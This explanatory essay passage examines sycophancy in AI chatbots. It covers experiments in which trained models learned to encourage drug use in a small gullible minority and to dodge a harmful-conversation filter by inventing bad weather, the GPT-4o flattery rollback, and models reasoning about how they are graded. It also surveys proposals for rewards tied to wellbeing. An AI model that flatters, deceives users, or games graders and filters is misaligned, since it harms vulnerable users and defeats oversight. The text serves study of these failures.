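Few real users would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the first situation with two kinds of user. Most responded well to honest advice, while a minority responded well to encouragement. The background information for this minority suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the researchers removed the hints about gullibility, because other differences between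 the users were enough to tell them apart.

Some invented numbers show why the size of the minority hardly matters. Suppose most users rate honest advice 8 out of 10 and encouragement 2, while the other 2% rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9:

| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
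| Encouragement only for the 2% | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

A model that can tell the two groups apart always gains by treating them differently, whether the minority is 2% or 0.2%. A smaller minority makes the gain smaller and perhaps harder to find, but the researchers saw little sign that the effect faded as the minority shrank.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking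 instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

The study's main weakness is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues decided what would please them, and admit that the smoking scenario in particular is unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would do so or how strongly a company's other rewards would counteract this effect.

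### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users soon saw this effect in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's longer account, from May 2, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including ones to memory, fresher data and the use of feedback. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes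 favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can lead to flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 10% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.68 to 0.63. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.64. The flattering answer wins whenever thumbs count for more than 20%, even if nobody wanted flattery and neither signal changed.

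OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its automatic behavior tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. These trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. All three could have improved if training had made the model better at earning approval through flattery. Only some of the expert testers, who spent time talking with the model, reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

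By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

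The episode confirms Williams and colleagues' warning that feedback from real users can push a deployed model toward flattery. There was no sign that the model singled out vulnerable users, which they also warned could happen. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

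GPT-4o was an extreme case, but other chatbots also affirm people more than other people do. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, present a benchmark for flattery that involves no false statement of fact. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that would threaten it. The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the answers of 11 models with those that people had written:

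| What the answer did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the way the user described the problem | 88% | 60% |

Some of these answers may have been good. A frightened person may need comfort first, and strangers on the internet may be blunter than a friend. The researchers accept that the right amount of validation depends on situation and culture.

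Another test avoids the comparison with people. The researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found all of these writers blameless. The researchers then had GPT-4o retell each story from the other side. A model with consistent standards should usually support only one of the two parties, whatever those standards are. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. This figure slightly overstates the problem if neither party was at fault in some conflicts, because the models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault.

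*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models explicitly approved of something the user had done or planned to do. When answering ordinary requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time on Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature.

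### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict described on Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to take their side or to challenge them.

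| Effect of the supportive replies, compared with the critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make repairs | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people in the critical condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the supportive condition. This is the closest the experiments came to measuring behavior, since the researchers did not follow up on whether anyone with a real conflict made peace.

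People whom the chatbot had supported still rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and, in both the imagined and the real conflicts, were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. These judgments also didn't depend on whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more.

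The researchers compared supportive replies with critical ones and had no neutral condition, because they had found that people often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery making them more stubborn. Either way, a reward based on the participants' ratings would have been higher for the replies that left them less willing to apologize.

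Cheng and colleagues argue that a company that rewards its model for immediate satisfaction would push it toward supporting users, and that a company that tracked how often people came back would have little commercial reason to stop. The experiments did not measure what participants thought once they knew that the chatbot would have backed either side, so we know what they approved of at the time, but not what they would have endorsed with that knowledge.

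### Comfort that leaves loneliness unchanged

Repeated conversations could widen the gap between how people feel after a chat and how they are doing. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, studies this in a simulation where a person's loneliness drifts over time and each dose of short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. The researchers compared agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing. The engagement-trained agents learned to bring immediate relief without improving the underlying condition.

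An earlier simulation, in *Machine Love* (2023), shows that the harm from optimizing for engagement may appear late. A simulated person moves around a grid in search of belonging, while a program keeps redesigning the grid. The squares differ in how strongly they attract the person and how well they meet that need. When the program optimized for engagement, the person's engagement and flourishing rose together at first. Then it settled on a grid full of squares that attracted the person strongly but did little to meet the need, and flourishing suffered. Anyone who had checked only the early stages would have concluded that engagement was a good measure of flourishing.

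Both results follow from the researchers' assumptions that comfort can do harm, or that attraction and satisfaction can differ, and the optimizers exploited this. The simulations don't establish whether lonely people who talk to real chatbots fare the same way, but they show that a person coming back and feeling better each time is weak evidence that her life is improving.

### The position in late 2026

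Companies now train and test against sycophancy, and their figures have improved. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary results for GPT-5, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that comes with the model, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet model, but also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A model can lower its sycophancy score just by disagreeing more often, so a useful test has to include users who are right.

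Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test of sycophancy with 3,298 messages, each inviting a model to agree with a user whose claim the researchers had already classified. In October 2026 they reported results for 14 models. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect they measured. Many chatbots now remember facts about their users, so this form of the problem could grow even if the models improve. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

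The same paper examines a newer source of the problem. Companies often replace human ratings in training with a language model that judges responses against written criteria. The researchers searched for values that sound good but might lead a judge to favor agreement, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model on criteria that either stressed or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with criteria that stressed these values than with criteria that played them down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to cause it. With values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. But the result means that a company could stop using human ratings and still reward flattery.

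Other writers argue that the incentives have changed less than the scores. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) maintains that training still relies heavily on signals of immediate satisfaction, such as conversation ratings. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's wellbeing, adds that companies with usage-based prices and customer-retention targets profit from longer conversations, even when a user would be better off talking less.

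### What the models may have learned to pursue

In most of these cases the reward did pay for flattery. Raters sometimes chose it, simulated users rewarded it by design, and real users gave it a thumbs-up. This is specification gaming, and it tells us that the reward was faulty. It doesn't tell us which concept training strengthened, because several would have earned the same reward:

| What training may have strengthened | What the model would do with a user who enjoys criticism |
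|---|---|
| A habit of agreeing and praising | Flatter him anyway |
| A concept of the user's approval | Criticize him |
| A concept of the grader's approval | Whatever it expects the grader to reward |

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model treated users differently according to what would please them, which suggests that its behavior was aimed at their approval. But a learned habit of encouraging people who seem dependent would produce the same behavior. The experiments also can't show whether the model aimed at the user's approval or the grader's, because the simulated users' ratings were the reward. Very narrow habits would not explain why the harmful behavior carried over to situations outside its training, including some quite different ones.

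Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement also rose when the model was first given a conversation with someone other than the user whose message followed, although such a conversation is a poor guide to what that user wants to hear. A long analytical text slightly reduced agreement. This looks more like a general tendency to agree in personal conversations than careful prediction of one user's approval, but the model may have treated the two people as one.

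Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. They had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it answered, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even in cases they had designed to make this difficult. They think it more likely that training had taught the model to find excuses for whatever earned reward than that the model cared about wellbeing and had strange ideas about it.

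Researchers can also test whether praise and agreement have a common source by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. They average the activations over answers that praise the user and subtract the average for neutral answers, then do the same for answers that accept a false claim. Each subtraction gives a direction in the network for one behavior. If removing the praise direction stops the praise but leaves the false agreement, the two behaviors depend on different mechanisms. It would then be less likely that a single concept of approval produces both, though such a concept could still work through two separate routes.

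The models' behavior suggests that sycophancy has several parts. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning increased some forms of it, while choosing the best of many answers reduced others. The strongest evidence that a model can represent its judge comes from Højmark and colleagues' programming tests of o3. A concept of the judge may or may not also drive flattery in ordinary conversation.

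The difference affects how reassuring the recent scores are. If flattery is a habit, training that penalizes it should weaken it in similar conversations. If the model flatters to win the grader's approval, the same training could teach it to be frank when it suspects a sycophancy test and leave it ready to flatter when it expects flattery to be rewarded. Models do sometimes consider tests and rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded, and Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

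## Ways to tie the reward to the person instead of the cue

People worry about friends they haven't seen for months, and some send money to strangers they will never meet. If Byrnes is right, this concern starts from a built-in reward that responds only to faces, voices and other cues, so some process must extend it to people who are out of sight. Some proposals for AI try to copy that process. Others still use smiles, but not as the reward.

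### How concern can outlast the cue

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains the extension with the example of a hidden spider. Seeing a spider activates many of the same learned concepts as suspecting that one is behind the sofa. It matters whether the brain uses that overlap before or after it produces the reward.

Byrnes's short-term predictor acts as a learned detector that feeds into the reward, so the thought of a hidden spider triggers a real negative reward. If only the value function had learned to link the thought with fear, it would unlearn the link, because no negative reward would follow. The same arrangement lets people get reward just by thinking. If you realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased now, though nobody is smiling at you.

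The detector could still unlearn the resemblance itself. Each time you thought of an absent friend, your built-in circuits would detect nobody, and the learned detector would respond a little less the next time. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that the brain prevents this by updating the detector only when a person is present:

change in response = gate × learning rate × (built-in signal − response)

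The gate is 1 when the built-in circuits detect a face, a voice or a human touch, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector responds to thoughts of your friend with a strength of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. Without a gate, 20 thoughts of her while she was away would reduce the response to 0.8 × 0.9^20, or about 0.10, but with the gate at 0 the response stays at 0.8.

Byrnes calls this account oversimplified. If the gate opened only for people, the detector would never be trained when no person was present, so something else would have to train it not to respond to objects such as teapots.

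Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how far such concern can reach. A supernatural being offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, and nobody would ever find out. He would refuse, although he has never seen the aliens and they may not have faces. He contrasts himself with an AI in training whose reward depends only on what its overseers can observe. When it breaks a small rule unnoticed and benefits, nothing lowers its reward, so it learns to break bigger ones.

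Byrnes thinks the difference is that his own reward also depends on what he is thinking, and the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. He considers this kind of reward necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI. A reward for satisfying curiosity also depends on the agent's thoughts, but he expects it to make matters worse.

### Learning to care about a cartoon character

Experiments at the University of Southern California suggest that people can also acquire concern for someone through ordinary learning. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Wachtel explains in *How the Brain Learns to Care* that participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday events, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen showed what the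 participant had gained or lost. Some participants gained when the character was happy, while for others the gains conflicted with the character's feelings.

The researchers then showed new scenes with the same character and no rewards. Participants who had gained from the character's happiness reported stronger empathy. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character and sometimes lost points if they chose a card it liked. Those who had learned to link its happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

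Credit assignment could explain this. The gains followed the character's happiness across scenes that looked quite different, so no single cue, such as a dog, predicted them as well as happiness did. But the character never hid its grief or smiled out of politeness, so it always looked as happy as it was, and participants may have come to value either the happiness or the appearance of it. Their concern continued after the reward stopped, but it was tracked only for the length of an experiment and might fade over months without reward.

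### Looking away

People who sympathize with someone find her suffering unpleasant. They can end the unpleasantness by helping her or by no longer noticing that she suffers. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that the same reward motivates both. The simplest way to avoid the feeling is to look away and think about something else. They can also persuade themselves that she is fine, that she doesn't matter or that she deserves it.

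People can even stop seeing someone as a person. Byrnes suggests that this happens when they pay attention to a deformity instead of a face, or think of the other person as an automaton without desires. The innate detectors then have less to respond to, and the reward mechanism treats the other person more like an object.

*Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* cites some research in which sharing another person's distress made people more likely to help, and other research in which it led them to avoid that person. Byrnes finds avoidance less puzzling than the fact that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion, and that anxiety makes it hard to look away.

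One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that innate sympathy has been a poor moral guide for most of history. Before the 18th century, people who saw slaves suffer every day rarely thought slavery was wrong. The reader concluded that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which later reshape what people feel. Byrnes's account can accommodate some of this, since slave owners had an obvious motive to see slaves as less than persons, but the example still means that seeing a real person does not guarantee concern for her.

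The mechanism also mistakenly triggers concern for objects and software. Byrnes gives the examples of teddy bears and of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient.

A home-care robot that lost reward whenever it noticed its client's pain could avoid the loss by turning its camera to the wall. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests also rewarding an AI for paying attention to people. The robot would then give up that reward by looking away, but it might still prefer to watch a cheerful neighbor instead of its client.

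### Labeling a concept inside the agent

After watching enough people, the robot will probably have its own concept of a life going well. Engineers could find that concept in its world model and give it a high value directly, without a smile detector. Byrnes proposed such a plan in 2023, with "human flourishing" as the concept, and Wentworth proposed a similar one in 2022. The engineers would also have to protect the new desire. They could turn off later updates to the value function, or make sure that this desire never faded and no other became as strong.

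To find the concept, the engineers might play videos to the robot and look for a pattern that becomes active whenever someone talks about human flourishing. But the pattern might stand for a person saying the words. A robot that valued that could play recordings of the phrase all day. Test scenes can help to distinguish the possibilities:

| Scene | Concept of flourishing | Concept of someone saying so | Concept of seeming to flourish |
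|---|---|---|---|
| A mayor praises his flourishing town while people starve in the street | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A thriving family never mentions the subject | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A cheerful family lives in a house with a slow gas leak | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The last test works only if both the robot and the engineers know about the leak. The engineers can't check whether the pattern responds correctly to harms they can't recognize themselves.

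Even the right concept may fail later. Byrnes describes a concept as a loose bundle of associations, which new technology or new ideas can break. He thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" largely means "good", so they judge whether a strange future counts as flourishing by their own feelings about it. An AI with only the labeled concept would lack those feelings, so it might extend the concept in ways that people would find absurd.

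The reader who raised the history of slavery doubted this too, because Anthropic's Claude models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes answers a similar objection by noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that sound strange may still resemble a model's training text. The models' performance is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would handle a change that nobody has written about.

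In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers labeling the AI's concepts of human emotions and using them in a pleasure or approval reward. The home-care robot's reward would then depend on its estimate of how the client feels, which could allow for the fact that a smile might be only polite. But this reward would also give the robot a reason to avoid evidence that she was miserable, as people do when they look away from someone's suffering.

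### Stopping the updates in time

In the earlier example of helping and flattery, the robot preferred to help for about 175 visits and then switched to flattery. If its designers had stopped updating the value function after 100 visits, the robot would have kept scoring helping at 0.79 and flattery at 0.73, so it would have kept helping. Its world model could still have learned new facts about the client's illness or her favorite songs.

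Byrnes thinks an AI could remain very capable under such a restriction, because planning relies mainly on knowledge of the world, which would keep growing. The values attached to learned habits do need updating, but engineers could keep them too weak to override the important values.

The method works in the example because the robot learned to value wellbeing before it had a concept of smiles. If it had learned about smiles first, there would have been no good time to stop. Engineers often stop training early to keep a program from fitting accidental details of its data, assuming that it learns the simple, true pattern first. In 2020 Wentworth described how an AI might similarly learn a simple model of human values before a more complicated model of how people had collected the data. Byrnes doubts that the concept designers want is usually the simpler one, because he expects an AI to learn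 about seeming honest before it learns about being honest.

He therefore prefers to block only certain updates, as the gate on the person detector does. He also corrected one of his own ideas in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He had associated blocked updates with kindness, but now thinks that by themselves they lead to things like phobias. For example, a person who panics at the thought of any spider may never learn that garden spiders are harmless. He cares about the distant aliens because his reward depends on whether he believes they are happy.

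Companies that train language models often use a restriction that looks similar. They subtract a penalty when an answer becomes more likely than it was in the original model:

adjusted reward = reward − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses about 0.30 from its score. A flattering answer that scores only 0.2 more than a frank one therefore stops gaining probability before it becomes 20 times as likely. Byrnes points out that this keeps a model's behavior from changing but doesn't do the same for its desires. It can limit the harm from a faulty reward, but an agent that is never allowed to act in unfamiliar ways can't come up with new strategies, which he thinks a useful advanced AI would need to do.

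### Adding approval to restrain pleasure

An agent with only a pleasure reward might force bliss on people. Byrnes hopes that an approval reward would counteract this, because in people it also produces pride, respect for others' wishes and a desire to follow social norms. Suppose the home-care robot scores its plans like this:

score = w × client's pleasure + client's approval

Here w is the weight of pleasure, and the other numbers are invented:

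| Plan | Pleasure | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Help her | 6 | 1 |
| Flatter her | 5 | 1.5 |
| Drug her against her will | 10 | −5 |

Helping beats flattery when w is above 0.5 and beats the drug when w is below 1.5, so the robot helps her at any weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Byrnes argues for such a middle range in general terms. A strong enough pleasure reward would override everything else and a weak enough one would have no effect, so at some strength in between it should matter without taking over.

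But the robot might find a way around the restraint. The pessimist in Byrnes's imaginary dialogue worries that an AI would slowly shift society's norms until people accepted imposed bliss. If the client's disapproval of the drug faded from −5 to 0, the drug would beat helping whenever w was above 0.25. Helping would still beat flattery only when w was above 0.5, so no value of w would make the robot help.

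The optimist replies that an AI with pride in respecting people would notice it was shifting their norms and think badly of the plan. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful AI could see where its actions were leading. The pessimist suspects that the optimist is being inconsistent, since the restraint now depends on the kind of long-range planning that made the pleasure reward dangerous. Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but that nobody knows the right balance. The example supports his view that the right balance is unknown, but it casts doubt on whether the problem is solvable, because a change in what the agent can do may leave no safe balance.

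### Pride in honesty without praise

An AI rewarded for a person's approval may learn only to seem honest. Byrnes looks for another route to honesty in how people acquire pride. Suppose Bob becomes a proud wine expert. He may have become one because the people he admires love wine and he enjoys their approval. Or he may love the taste, so he finds people who talk about wine exciting, comes to admire them, and then takes pride in being someone they would admire.

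Byrnes wants to use the second route, with a dislike of confusion in place of the taste for wine. Engineers would build in a penalty for being confused and a reward for coming to understand something. The AI would then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and come to take pride in doing the same. That pride would originate in the pleasure of understanding, which flattery cannot provide.

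The weakest step in the argument is from wanting to understand something to wanting to share it. A home-care robot that hates being confused has a reason to find out whether its client missed a pill, but no reason to tell her. Byrnes concedes that any agent with goals will want to avoid confusion, and that this alone doesn't make it safer. He thinks that thoughts about one's own confusion and thoughts about other people's affect each other, but he is still unsure how.

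Byrnes's main evidence is his own temperament. He thinks this kind of pleasure explains his scrupulous honesty and his urge to share what he has figured out. In the debate he imagines, a pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on such a convoluted mechanism in an AI that can modify itself. An optimist replies that nobody would have thought of the mechanism without the human example, and that a simpler principle may lie behind it. Byrnes also wants the AI to care somewhat about real people's approval, so that it respects their wishes, but this brings back some of the risk of flattery. He currently favors this plan over the others he has considered, but expects it to fail.

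### Treating a smile as evidence

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant share a reward function. The reward depends on a goal that only the person knows at first, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what she does. Her smiles and other reactions are evidence about the goal and bring no reward themselves.

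Suppose the home-care robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its client enjoys a certain record. It expects her to smile with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. It plays a few bars, and she smiles. By Bayes' rule:

P(enjoys it | smile) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose the robot could force her face into a smile. She would then smile with probability 1 whether she enjoyed the record or not:

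P(enjoys it | forced smile) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The robot learns nothing and gains nothing. The same is true if it holds a photo of a smiling face up to its own camera, as long as it understands where the image comes from.

The robot also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose playing the whole record is worth 1 if she enjoys it and −2 if it gives her a headache, while leaving it off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, playing the record is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the robot should leave it off. If it asks first and she answers honestly, it can play the record only when she wants it, which is worth 0.5 on average.

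Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person built a house from one of more than 10^400 possible blueprints, and the assistant couldn't see which one. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method hardly helped. The researchers then trained a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next actions, and used those predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

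With simulated people, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the actions the person needed from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others.

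During training, though, the software had access to the blueprint and could calculate the true reward, which no one can do for an old woman's wellbeing. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a simulated user a written task and having another language model judge whether the assistant completed it. Fooling the user would then earn nothing by itself. But the judge's verdict would be a new proxy, and the assistant might learn to fool the judge.

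### When the robot misunderstands the person

The calculation with the record depends on the robot knowing how often its client smiles out of politeness. Suppose she dislikes the record but smiles politely 70% of the time, and the robot still assumes 20%. Over ten evenings she smiles seven times. Starting from even odds, the robot calculates:

odds that she enjoys it = (0.9 / 0.2)^7 × (0.1 / 0.8)^3 ≈ 73

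The robot becomes almost 99% certain that she enjoys a record she dislikes. With the correct figure of 70%, the odds would be (0.9 / 0.7)^7 × (0.1 / 0.3)^3 ≈ 0.22, or a probability of about 18%. The robot behaves much like one that seeks smiles, even though it doesn't seek them, and more evenings of the same kind will make it more certain.

How much such errors matter in general depends on their form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the model of a person can in the worst case lead to an arbitrarily large error about what she wants. But their proof uses errors placed exactly on the actions that the robot happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a further assumption about how behavior depends on preferences, they proved a more hopeful result:

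average squared error about her goals ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of her behavior

The constant c is larger when behavior reveals preferences more clearly. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error about her goals. In tests with simulated biases and real human data, small errors in the model did not cause large errors about goals. But the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

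Other studies show how people's ordinary mistakes mislead a robot. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly treating people as roughly rational did far more damage to a robot's learning than their irrationality did. A shortsighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one farther away, and the robot concludes that she prefers the small one. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realize this concludes that she values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

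Laidlaw and colleagues had to deal with this problem even in Minecraft. Simulated people who maximized their reward built much faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly, while those who only imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning worked best. The recordings came from only five people, which was enough for building houses but would be very little for learning how people express pain or contentment.

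People can make the robot's task easier by acting as teachers. For example, the client might exaggerate a frown so that the robot notices. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the best strategies involve this kind of teaching, but calculating them exactly takes too long for a robot at work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient ways for a person and an assistant to learn nearly optimal strategies over repeated interactions. Both have to follow the method, though, and a tired client may not.

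*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a hidden goal to find. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values have no common measure. If he was right, the client may care about both her safety and her independence without any fact about how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Even a robot that is uncertain which goal she has would then be wrong to assume that she has a single consistent one. This objection weakens the claim that an assistance game can find the true reward, but not the narrower point that the robot learns nothing from a forced smile.

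### Asking after the outcome is known

A simpler change is to collect approval later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a person who rates a chatbot right after a conversation has to predict how its advice will turn out. The chatbot can make that prediction too optimistic. If she rates the advice after seeing the result, empty promises no longer raise the rating.

Waiting for real results would be slow and could expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated the results. In their main test, a chatbot advised shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A large language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and rated the chatbot. In the new method, the shopper learned whether the product had the feature before rating the chatbot. This information came from a fixed list of product features, so the chatbot's claims could not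 affect it.

The researchers measured how well each purchase served the shopper. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. These are the results for one version of Meta's Llama-2-7B:

| Training of the chatbot | Shopper's satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Value of the purchase |
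|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on early ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The one trained on later ratings said when no product met the shopper's needs, which was less pleasant to hear. The method still worked with the weaker simulator, whose mistakes at least didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the shopper.

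Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| Result | Trained on early ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, and the difference became clear only from the outcome. A company that looked only at early ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The effects of the training also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on early ratings and 0.667 after training on later ones.

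Shopping suits this method because a product either has a feature or it doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. Liang and colleagues prove that later ratings approach a perfect judgment as the rater sees further ahead. The remaining error is proportional to γ^(N+1), where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps the rater sees. When distant results matter a lot, as with exercises that keep someone walking next year, γ is close to 1 and the error shrinks very slowly as N grows. The simulation would then have to reach much further ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate methods.

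Companies could also base the reward on what people do over time. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that predicts several kinds of user behavior at different later times instead of a single immediate reaction. Engineers can see which behavior a model is exploiting and change that part of the reward. But these behaviors are cues too, since a user who comes back next week may have found the chatbot useful or become dependent on it.

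Later ratings also can't show that the person giving them has been changed, for example by altering the client's brain so that a chair by the window satisfies her.

### The updating dilemma

Suppose a home-care robot learns what to want from a nurse's labels, which mark each client as healthy or sick. At first the labels are mostly right. Then a new drug makes sick people look rested and cheerful, and the nurse labels them healthy. If the robot's desires keep updating, it learns to want the drug's effects, and each update fits its desires more closely to the nurse's errors.

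Now suppose the designers stop the updates before the drug appears. The robot keeps its current concept of being well, which might combine walking, eating with appetite and seeing friends. Years later, a client spends her days with distant friends in a virtual world, hardly walks and takes a harmless medicine that removes her appetite. The robot's desire hasn't changed, but it no longer clearly applies to her, because only some parts of the old concept fit her.

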